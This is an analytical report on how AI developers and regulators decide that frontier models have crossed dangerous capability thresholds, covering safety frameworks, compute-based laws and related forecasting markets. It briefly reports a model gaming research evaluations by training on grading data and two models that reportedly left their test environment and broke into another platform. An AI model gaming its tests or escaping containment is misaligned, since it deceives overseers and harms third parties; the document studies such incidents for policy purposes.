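
Forecasts remain useful to people who care about the resolution itself. A company whose contract depends on an expert panel's verdict should want a forecast of that verdict that accounts for the panel's delays and mistakes. Short-term forecasts of a named benchmark also remain fairly useful if the criteria specify the version and setup, because the forecasts resolve quickly and forecasters can build a track record.

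Changes in a long-running forecast are informative too, if the criteria stay the same. The median date for Metaculus' harder AGI question recently moved earlier, which is good evidence that its forecasters came to expect faster progress toward those criteria. The size of a change is harder to interpret. With the recognition and false-declaration rates in the first example, a 10-point rise in the probability forecasters assign to AGI raises the forecast by only 5.5 points.

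It is a mistake to treat that median as the expected arrival date of AGI, or to average it with the price of a contract on a company's announcement. Small probabilities are unreliable in markets that pay no interest and settle years from now, because a price of several cents may mostly reflect the cost of tying up money. The fact that a question is still open is poor evidence that no system has crossed the threshold, especially if nobody has run the tests.

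## How do AI companies decide that a dangerous capability level has been reached?

A forecasting question about AI can stay open for years, but a company has to decide before releasing a new model whether the model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for these decisions. Each framework sets capability thresholds, describes the testing, and lists what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold. Some laws now require such frameworks, but each company still chooses most of its own thresholds and judges its own models.

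Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version in early December. The table compares it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
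| Evidence | Automated tests, attempts by experts to misuse the model, trials with volunteers | Automated tests, then deeper studies with experts | Early-warning tests with an alert level below the threshold |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
| Retesting | A risk report every three to six months, with updates for much stronger public models | Each major new model, and updates that add unexpected ability | Regularly, so that an alert comes before the threshold |
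| What follows | Safeguards against misuse and theft, which Anthropic already applies | Safeguards before release | A response plan at the alert, and safeguards before release at the threshold |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of the policy. At all three companies, the people who make the final decision work for the company that wants to release the model.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

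The best-documented decision of this kind is about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on May 22, 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's earlier models had operated under ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 applied to any model that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

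The procedure had four steps:

1. Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. This meant a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques.
2. Staff tried to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. They had to identify the likeliest routes to harm, test for the necessary skills, and show that a realistic attacker could not draw those skills out of a version without safety training. They also had to forecast how much the results would improve before the next assessment.
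3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether this case was good enough.
4. If it was not, Anthropic had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. It also had to check that the model did not need ASL-4.

Anthropic started preparing ASL-3 safeguards before it tested Claude Opus 4. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold that ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient, but it saw some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic then decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next frontier model whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to learn from using them.

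Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several of the weapons-related tests. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. In one trial described in the model's system card (the document a company publishes about a model's testing), volunteers planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released the same day, improved less and stayed under ASL-2.

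Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

The protections included classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model, including limits on how fast data could leave its secure systems.

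### Ruling out a threshold

Under a rule-out standard, safeguards apply unless the developer can show that a model has not reached the threshold. A positive finding instead requires evidence that the model has reached it. The two standards give different results whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it at least triples novices' chance of success. A small trial finds that the model multiplies that chance by 2.5, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.2. The interval includes values both below and above three, so the company can neither make a positive finding nor rule the threshold out. It must therefore add safeguards under a rule-out standard, but not under a positive-finding standard. If a larger trial narrowed the interval to between 2.2 and 2.8, the company could rule out the threshold even though the model hadn't changed.

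A rule-out standard gives a company a reason to test well, since poor tests leave it with safeguards it may not need. If safeguards required a positive finding, a company could avoid them by testing very little. The drawback of a rule-out standard is that a company may spend a long time protecting a model that was never dangerous. In a footnote to Version 2.2, Anthropic warned of a "substantial period" when it could not rule out the risk, even though models might not be demonstrably close to the threshold.

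Version 2.2 did not specify how much doubt was acceptable, so two executives could accept either a 2% or a 10% chance that the threshold had been crossed. A rule-out standard moves the burden of proof to the developer, but a developer that is also the judge can still lower the standard of proof.

### Did Anthropic ever settle the question?

Anthropic does not appear to have published a verdict on Opus 4 itself. Nine months after the release, Anthropic (2026) described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A large trial in a real laboratory, which Anthropic supported, also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

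Anthropic's wording became firmer in 2026. It wrote of Claude Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having" the ability to help with known weapons, which it now calls CB-1, and of the next version, Mythos 5.1, that "we judge that the model has" it. The later statement is a positive finding, although Anthropic held it with some uncertainty. It came more than a year after the Opus 4 decision and used a slightly different threshold, which covers only chemical and biological weapons.

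The finding that the threshold had been crossed made little practical difference, because Anthropic had already been acting as though it had. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. A year's delay in recognizing a dangerous capability does much less harm if the safeguards don't depend on recognizing it.

That is only true if the safeguards work, and a company that acts early on a threshold can still be late to recognize that its safeguards have failed. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The discovery led Anthropic to revise an earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though the risk remained "low" at worst.

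### A market on the word "qualify"

A forecasting question that depends on a finding is hard to resolve when the company's decision is precautionary. Manifold had a market on whether the first Anthropic model to "qualify" as ASL-3 would do so because of misuse or because of its autonomy. According to *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, a copy of the market, it would resolve on the first clear disclosure that Anthropic had trained a model and "found it to qualify". The copy shows a 90% chance that the reason would be misuse. Its latest clarification dates from May 1, 2025, three weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.

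The market relied on Anthropic's original 2023 policy, in which an ASL described a model. In October 2024, Anthropic redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards, so a model could require ASL-3 safeguards but, strictly speaking, could no longer "qualify as" ASL-3. In response, the market's creator promised to resolve it "yes" if Anthropic claimed to have passed its weapons threshold before its thresholds for AI research or for software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

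The Opus 4 decision fits the market's purpose but not its wording. Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, and because of misuse, so most traders would probably have expected a "yes". But Anthropic had not "found" that the model qualified, and explicitly declined to claim that it had passed the threshold. Under a literal reading of the criteria, the market would have stayed open until a later positive finding, such as the one for Mythos 5.1.

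The literal reading could even have reversed the answer. By 2026 AI models could complete software tasks much longer than eight hours. If Anthropic had announced that it had passed that threshold before it made a positive finding on weapons, the market would have had to resolve "no", even though Anthropic first adopted ASL-3 because of concern about weapons.

A question about whether Anthropic would apply ASL-3 safeguards would have had a clear answer on May 22, 2025. It would be a good question about the company's behavior, but it would have resolved before anyone knew whether AI could help a novice build a weapon.

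### OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's alerts

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out computer tasks, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, the same precautionary treatment for cyberattacks. In both cases OpenAI added the safeguards that a "High" model requires, so anyone counting its "High" models has to decide whether to include precautionary cases.

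Google DeepMind's framework is meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches a dangerous threshold, which the company calls a Critical Capability Level. The alert level has to be below the threshold by at least the amount a model's test score is expected to rise between tests. For example, if scores rise five points a month and the company tests every three months, the gap has to be at least 15 points. If progress speeds up to eight points a month, a model could gain 24 points between tests and cross both levels before anyone noticed.

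In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and it sped up its work on safeguards in response. An alert does not mean that a model has reached the critical level, so it is not a false alarm if the model turns out to be below that level. An alert also commits the company to less than Anthropic's approach, which was to put the full safeguards in place while it was still uncertain whether a model had crossed its threshold.

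### Asking the staff

Automated AI research is harder to test for, because no short exercise reproduces a year of work by a research team. OpenAI's framework has a leading and a lagging indicator for its highest level. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is that, for several months, a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The lagging indicator is much easier to verify, but it is met only after AI research has run at five times its old speed for months.

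Until February 2026, Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. The company said that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

One reason was that the tests had become too easy. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the April 2026 model exceeded top human performance on every automated research task. In one task, it made a piece of code run 399 times faster, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6. It also found two new ways to game the tests, including training on the data used to grade it. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the final scores.

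Because those tests could no longer measure progress, Anthropic also used a staff survey and examples of where the model fell short of Anthropic's researchers. For Opus 4.6, none of 16 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. For Mythos Preview, one of 18 thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on that software.

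These samples are too small to show much. If the 18 were a random sample of staff, one "yes" would be compatible with anywhere from about 0.1% to 27% of all staff agreeing. The increase from none to one could easily be chance. The respondents also work for the company whose model they are judging, and they may disagree about what an entry-level researcher does.

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, the research group that measures AI time horizons, 16 experienced software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR cited its own research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated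 answers to surveys like Anthropic's. It also objected that the company's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Staff surveys provide some information that benchmarks can't, because the respondents use the models every day on real, unpublished research. If half of the staff said a model could replace a colleague, that would be hard to dismiss. Surveys are much less useful in close cases, when a company most needs evidence.

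### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic has since changed its threshold from what one model can do to how fast AI is improving. Under Version 3.4, a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would meet the threshold. So would a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if the following conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
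- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

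In the July 2026 revision, Anthropic settled a case that the earlier wording had left unclear. Research might become so much harder that the rate of progress would halve without AI, while AI keeps it at the old rate. AI would then have doubled the rate relative to progress without it, but nobody would observe any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is supposed to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

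In its next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident" than before. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also acknowledged that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

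METR read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

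METR also estimated Anthropic's more recent rate of progress, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, but stressed that this was a personal view, not METR's. Outsiders can't easily check either judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up too.

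*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filings for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company announced its own conclusion. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had determined that the threshold was met. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, that model itself did not meet the threshold.

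These statements are compatible because Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The words "observe or expect" let the company act before the evidence is complete, which is useful when much of it arrives late. But they also make the event hard to date. If an expectation is enough, the company meets the threshold when its forecast changes. The filing did not specify which future models the company had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

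If Cotra is right, or if July's models had already crossed the threshold, the recognition lag could have been anywhere from a few days to almost four months, or longer. If the doubling has not happened yet, recognition came before the event.

### The end of the commitment to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability threshold. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready, Anthropic still had to stop training models as capable as that one until the security was in place.

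Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, ended that unilateral commitment. It separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promised to delay development of very capable models as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors. It promised the same if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such models can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

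Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. One company may also be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. A RAND report had called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its public case was weak because it was uncertain whether models had reached one.

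The last reason is a direct drawback of late recognition. The rule-out standard worked inside Anthropic, where executives could act on doubt, but not as a signal to others, because "we can't rule it out" gives a government a much less persuasive reason to regulate an industry than "this model can do it".

Version 3 also dropped the rule-out standard for automated research. Under Versions 3.0 and 3.4, Anthropic considers the research threshold met when the company "determines" that it is. Anthropic could therefore report in August that it had not met the threshold, even though its estimate was just below two and the true value had a plausible chance of being higher than two. Under the old standard, it would have been very hard to rule out that the threshold had been met.

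### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

Critics argue that Anthropic weakens its commitments when they are about to apply. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic had dropped that promise in March 2025. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that its board must approve every change, and that the current policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. That policy did not include the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, later argued that Version 3.0 of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

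The timing of several other changes supports the critics:

- In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. It had come to believe that the level it originally chose did not require ASL-3.
- On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that misuse of weapons knowledge was more likely to come from users who bypassed the safeguards than from a stolen model.
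- On February 24, 2026, two weeks after calling the entry-level researcher threshold increasingly difficult to rule out, Anthropic replaced it with one based on the pace of progress.

Each change has a reasonable explanation, and companies do learn more about a threshold as they approach it, so it is hard to tell whether they revised a threshold because of what they learned or because the change was convenient. If revisions came only from learning, some should make thresholds easier to reach, and at least one partly did. Version 3.0's threshold for new kinds of weapons required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but a May 2026 revision lowered this to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The same revision also made the threshold harder to reach in another way, since a model now has to substitute for rare experts, not just help significantly. Anthropic also declared its research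 threshold met only four months after last revising it, which would be unlikely if it always moved thresholds out of reach.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have weakened more clearly than the thresholds themselves. Version 2.2 also had a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which required at least security against theft by states. Version 3.4 ties a similar threshold to the company's own plans, such as ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, and outside review of its risk reports. Security against theft by states is now one of the recommendations for the industry.

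Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause when its policy doesn't require it to. On November 30, less than three weeks after the company declared the research threshold met, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is narrower than the old commitment, which also covered development. Outsiders now have to predict what Anthropic's executives will choose as well as when a model will reach a threshold, whereas the old policy determined much of what the company had to do once a threshold was reached.

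## How do laws decide that an AI system has crossed a line?

The European Union, California and New York all set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Lawmakers want a line that applies to every developer and that an outsider could check. AI companies instead set their own thresholds by what a model can do, and they judge their own models.

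### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data. For most language models it is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of words) it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens needs about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is where the EU draws its line.

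The main advantage of this number is that a developer knows it early. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. They will take 29 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the company knows on the first day, and probably when it reserves the chips, that the model will cross the line. Dangerous abilities, however, become known only through testing or use. The EU's lawmakers noted in the preamble to their AI Act that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market (European Commission, *Recital 111*).

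*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists other advantages. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small developers. A company that cuts compute to stay under the line will usually get a weaker model, whereas it could train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it less capable.

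Checking the number is harder in practice. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex designs and to verify training runs, including undeclared ones. Regulators can demand the figures, but the public mostly can't check them because, as Costa's audit found, developers of closed systems often disclose too little.

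### The EU's procedure

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those "with systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Only the European Commission can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office.

A model can enter this category in two ways. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can also designate a model that it finds to be equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out most of the procedure:

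| Step | Who acts | What they must show | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Developer | That the model meets the condition or will meet it | Two weeks after it does, or after it becomes known that it will |
| Contest | Developer | That the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics | Together with the notification |
| Ruling on the contest | Commission | Only that the developer's arguments are not sufficiently substantiated | None stated |
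| Alert | Scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete EU-wide risk, or that a model belongs in the category | None stated |
| Designation | Commission | That the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, judged by listed criteria | None stated |
| Reassessment of a designation | Developer | Objective, detailed and new reasons | At least six months after the last decision |

The two-week limit can expire before training ends. Lawmakers intended this, since according to the preamble (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 112*), developers allocate computing in advance and so can know before training is complete whether a model will meet the threshold. In the example above, a company that knew on the first day would have to notify the Commission by about the middle of its 29-day run.

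Above the compute line, inconclusive evidence leaves a model in the category, much as under the rule-out standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. The important difference is that the Commission, which doesn't sell the model, decides whether the developer has shown that the model doesn't belong. Below the line, the burden shifts to the Commission, which must find that a model belongs in the category before the duties apply.

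The Commission can consider the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use when making that finding. Some of these criteria concern reach rather than ability. Under the list as passed in 2024, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A widely used model of middling ability could therefore qualify.

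The scientific panel can alert the Commission to models it has overlooked. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members, most of them academics, in June 2026. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert requires a majority of all members, which means 31 votes. The members need only "reason to suspect" a problem, but they must give the relevant facts and their reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to.

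These experts are far easier to hold to account than the token holders who settle disputes on Polymarket, because the European Commission publishes their names, biographies and declarations of interest. One of the experts is Miles Brundage, who drew up the ten-task bet with Gary Marcus.

### What the EU has done so far

No designation, contested classification or panel alert appears to be public as of early December 2026. Developers may still have contested classifications, because they submit their notifications and arguments through a confidential system. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission doesn't appear to have done so. Since a model can enter the category without any public decision, a forecasting question about whether it has done so would have to rely on that list, once it is published, or on the developer.

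The procedure is also new. Developers have had to notify the Commission since August 2, 2025, but its enforcement powers began a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

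Incidents prompted the first enforcement work. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

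The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, to which the panel contributed questions. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, describes these requests and mentions "first enforcement actions", but does not mention an alert.

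Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Yet the duty to notify can begin during training, which would make little sense if the Act excluded every unreleased model. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

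The compute threshold probably worked in this case, since both companies' leading models almost certainly exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But regulators can use it only to identify which models to watch. The EU found out what the models had done only because there was an incident and a company was willing to disclose it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, after the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's. Both set the compute threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's, and both add a test of the developer's size.

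| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Compute | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Revenue | More than $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million a year |
| Main duty before any harm | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time of release | Publish a safety framework |
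| Incident report | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The revenue test is easy to verify but doesn't measure what a model can do. A new company with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model and still avoid the heaviest duties. In California, it would have to publish a report on its model and disclose incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework.

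Neither state decides whether a model is dangerous. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their own thresholds for "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The compute and revenue tests determine which developers must publish one. If a company breaks its framework, the state can fine it.

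The incident rules apply after something has gone wrong, and both deadlines start when the developer recognizes the incident, so neither limits the delay before that. If a model causes harm on January 1 and the developer discovers it on June 1, the report to California is due on June 16. New York's shorter deadline would make the report due on June 4, assuming the developer concluded on June 1 that an incident had occurred.

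California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the incident might not qualify.

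### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed a comparable law by December 4, 2026, but members had made three major proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

They differ most in what happens by default. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a model would stay unreleased while the regulator was undecided. Under a power to block, which all three include, the model can go ahead until the government acts. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they have often been for biological weapons.

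The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would apply before an AI system is released and after it causes harm. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see evidence that outsiders now get late or never. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

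### How well compute tracks ability

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy". Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. They also list exceptions, such as a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations that can only play chess or transcribe speech. These exceptions are easy to judge because the model is obviously narrow.

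Models that need less compute to reach the same ability are a bigger problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU's threshold. V3 outperformed the original GPT-4, whose training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by outside estimates. Developers had cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 about sixfold in 21 months, or nearly threefold each year.

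Compute used while a model is running also makes it more capable. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup at maximum reasoning effort than at medium, with the same training compute. None of these laws counts compute used this way. The EU's total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but only work done before release. A model just under a legal threshold could therefore be more capable when it reasons at length than a model just over the threshold that answers quickly.

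CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, questions whether training compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, criterion for risk, and these gaps support that doubt. The chess model shows that it isn't sufficient. Whether it is necessary matters more for safety, because a dangerous model below the compute threshold could escape attention.

### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* defends using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, but argues that regulators should not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

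Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a compute threshold flags 50 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Regulators who treated every flagged model as dangerous would be wrong about 41 of the 50. But the threshold would still be quite useful for choosing which models to examine, since regulators could skip three-quarters of the 200 and still examine 9 of the 10 dangerous ones.

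The strength of this defense depends on whether the law can still cover the tenth model. In the EU, the panel can raise an alert and the Commission can designate the model, so the compute threshold is only a first step. SB 53 gives California no way to add a model that used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's threshold is therefore final for models below it, even though the law was not written to judge their safety.

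However, the EU's second route only helps if the Commission uses it. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year but gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It would need those criteria to designate a model below the threshold.

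### Should the line move up or down?

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act. This takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The AI Act requires such updates "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no schedule.

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that experts including Yoshua Bengio, now a member of the scientific panel, also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming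 test*). The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the text of July 27.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what it is meant to detect. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a threshold for detecting them should rise as leading developers use more compute. But the harms the European Commission lists, such as help with biological weapons, depend on what a model can do, not on how it ranks against other models. A threshold meant to catch those harms should fall as developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute.

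The two readings diverge quickly. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple. At that rate, each would have grown 27-fold in the three years since EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023. A threshold that kept pace with the leading models would have risen from 10<sup>25</sup> to 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One that tracked a fixed level of ability would have fallen to about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> and would cover a large share of all general-purpose models. Leaving the number unchanged is a compromise between the two, though probably not a deliberate one.

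Raising the line would help the AI Office, a small regulator, by letting it concentrate on fewer models. It would be safer if the Commission were also ready to designate capable models that fell below the new line. Adding benchmarks, which the Act allows, would measure ability more directly, but it would bring back the problems of tests that change, disappear or give one model two scores.

California can move its line by updating the definitions in SB 53. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The legislature would then have to pass them, which adds time.

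## What does late recognition cost those who must act?

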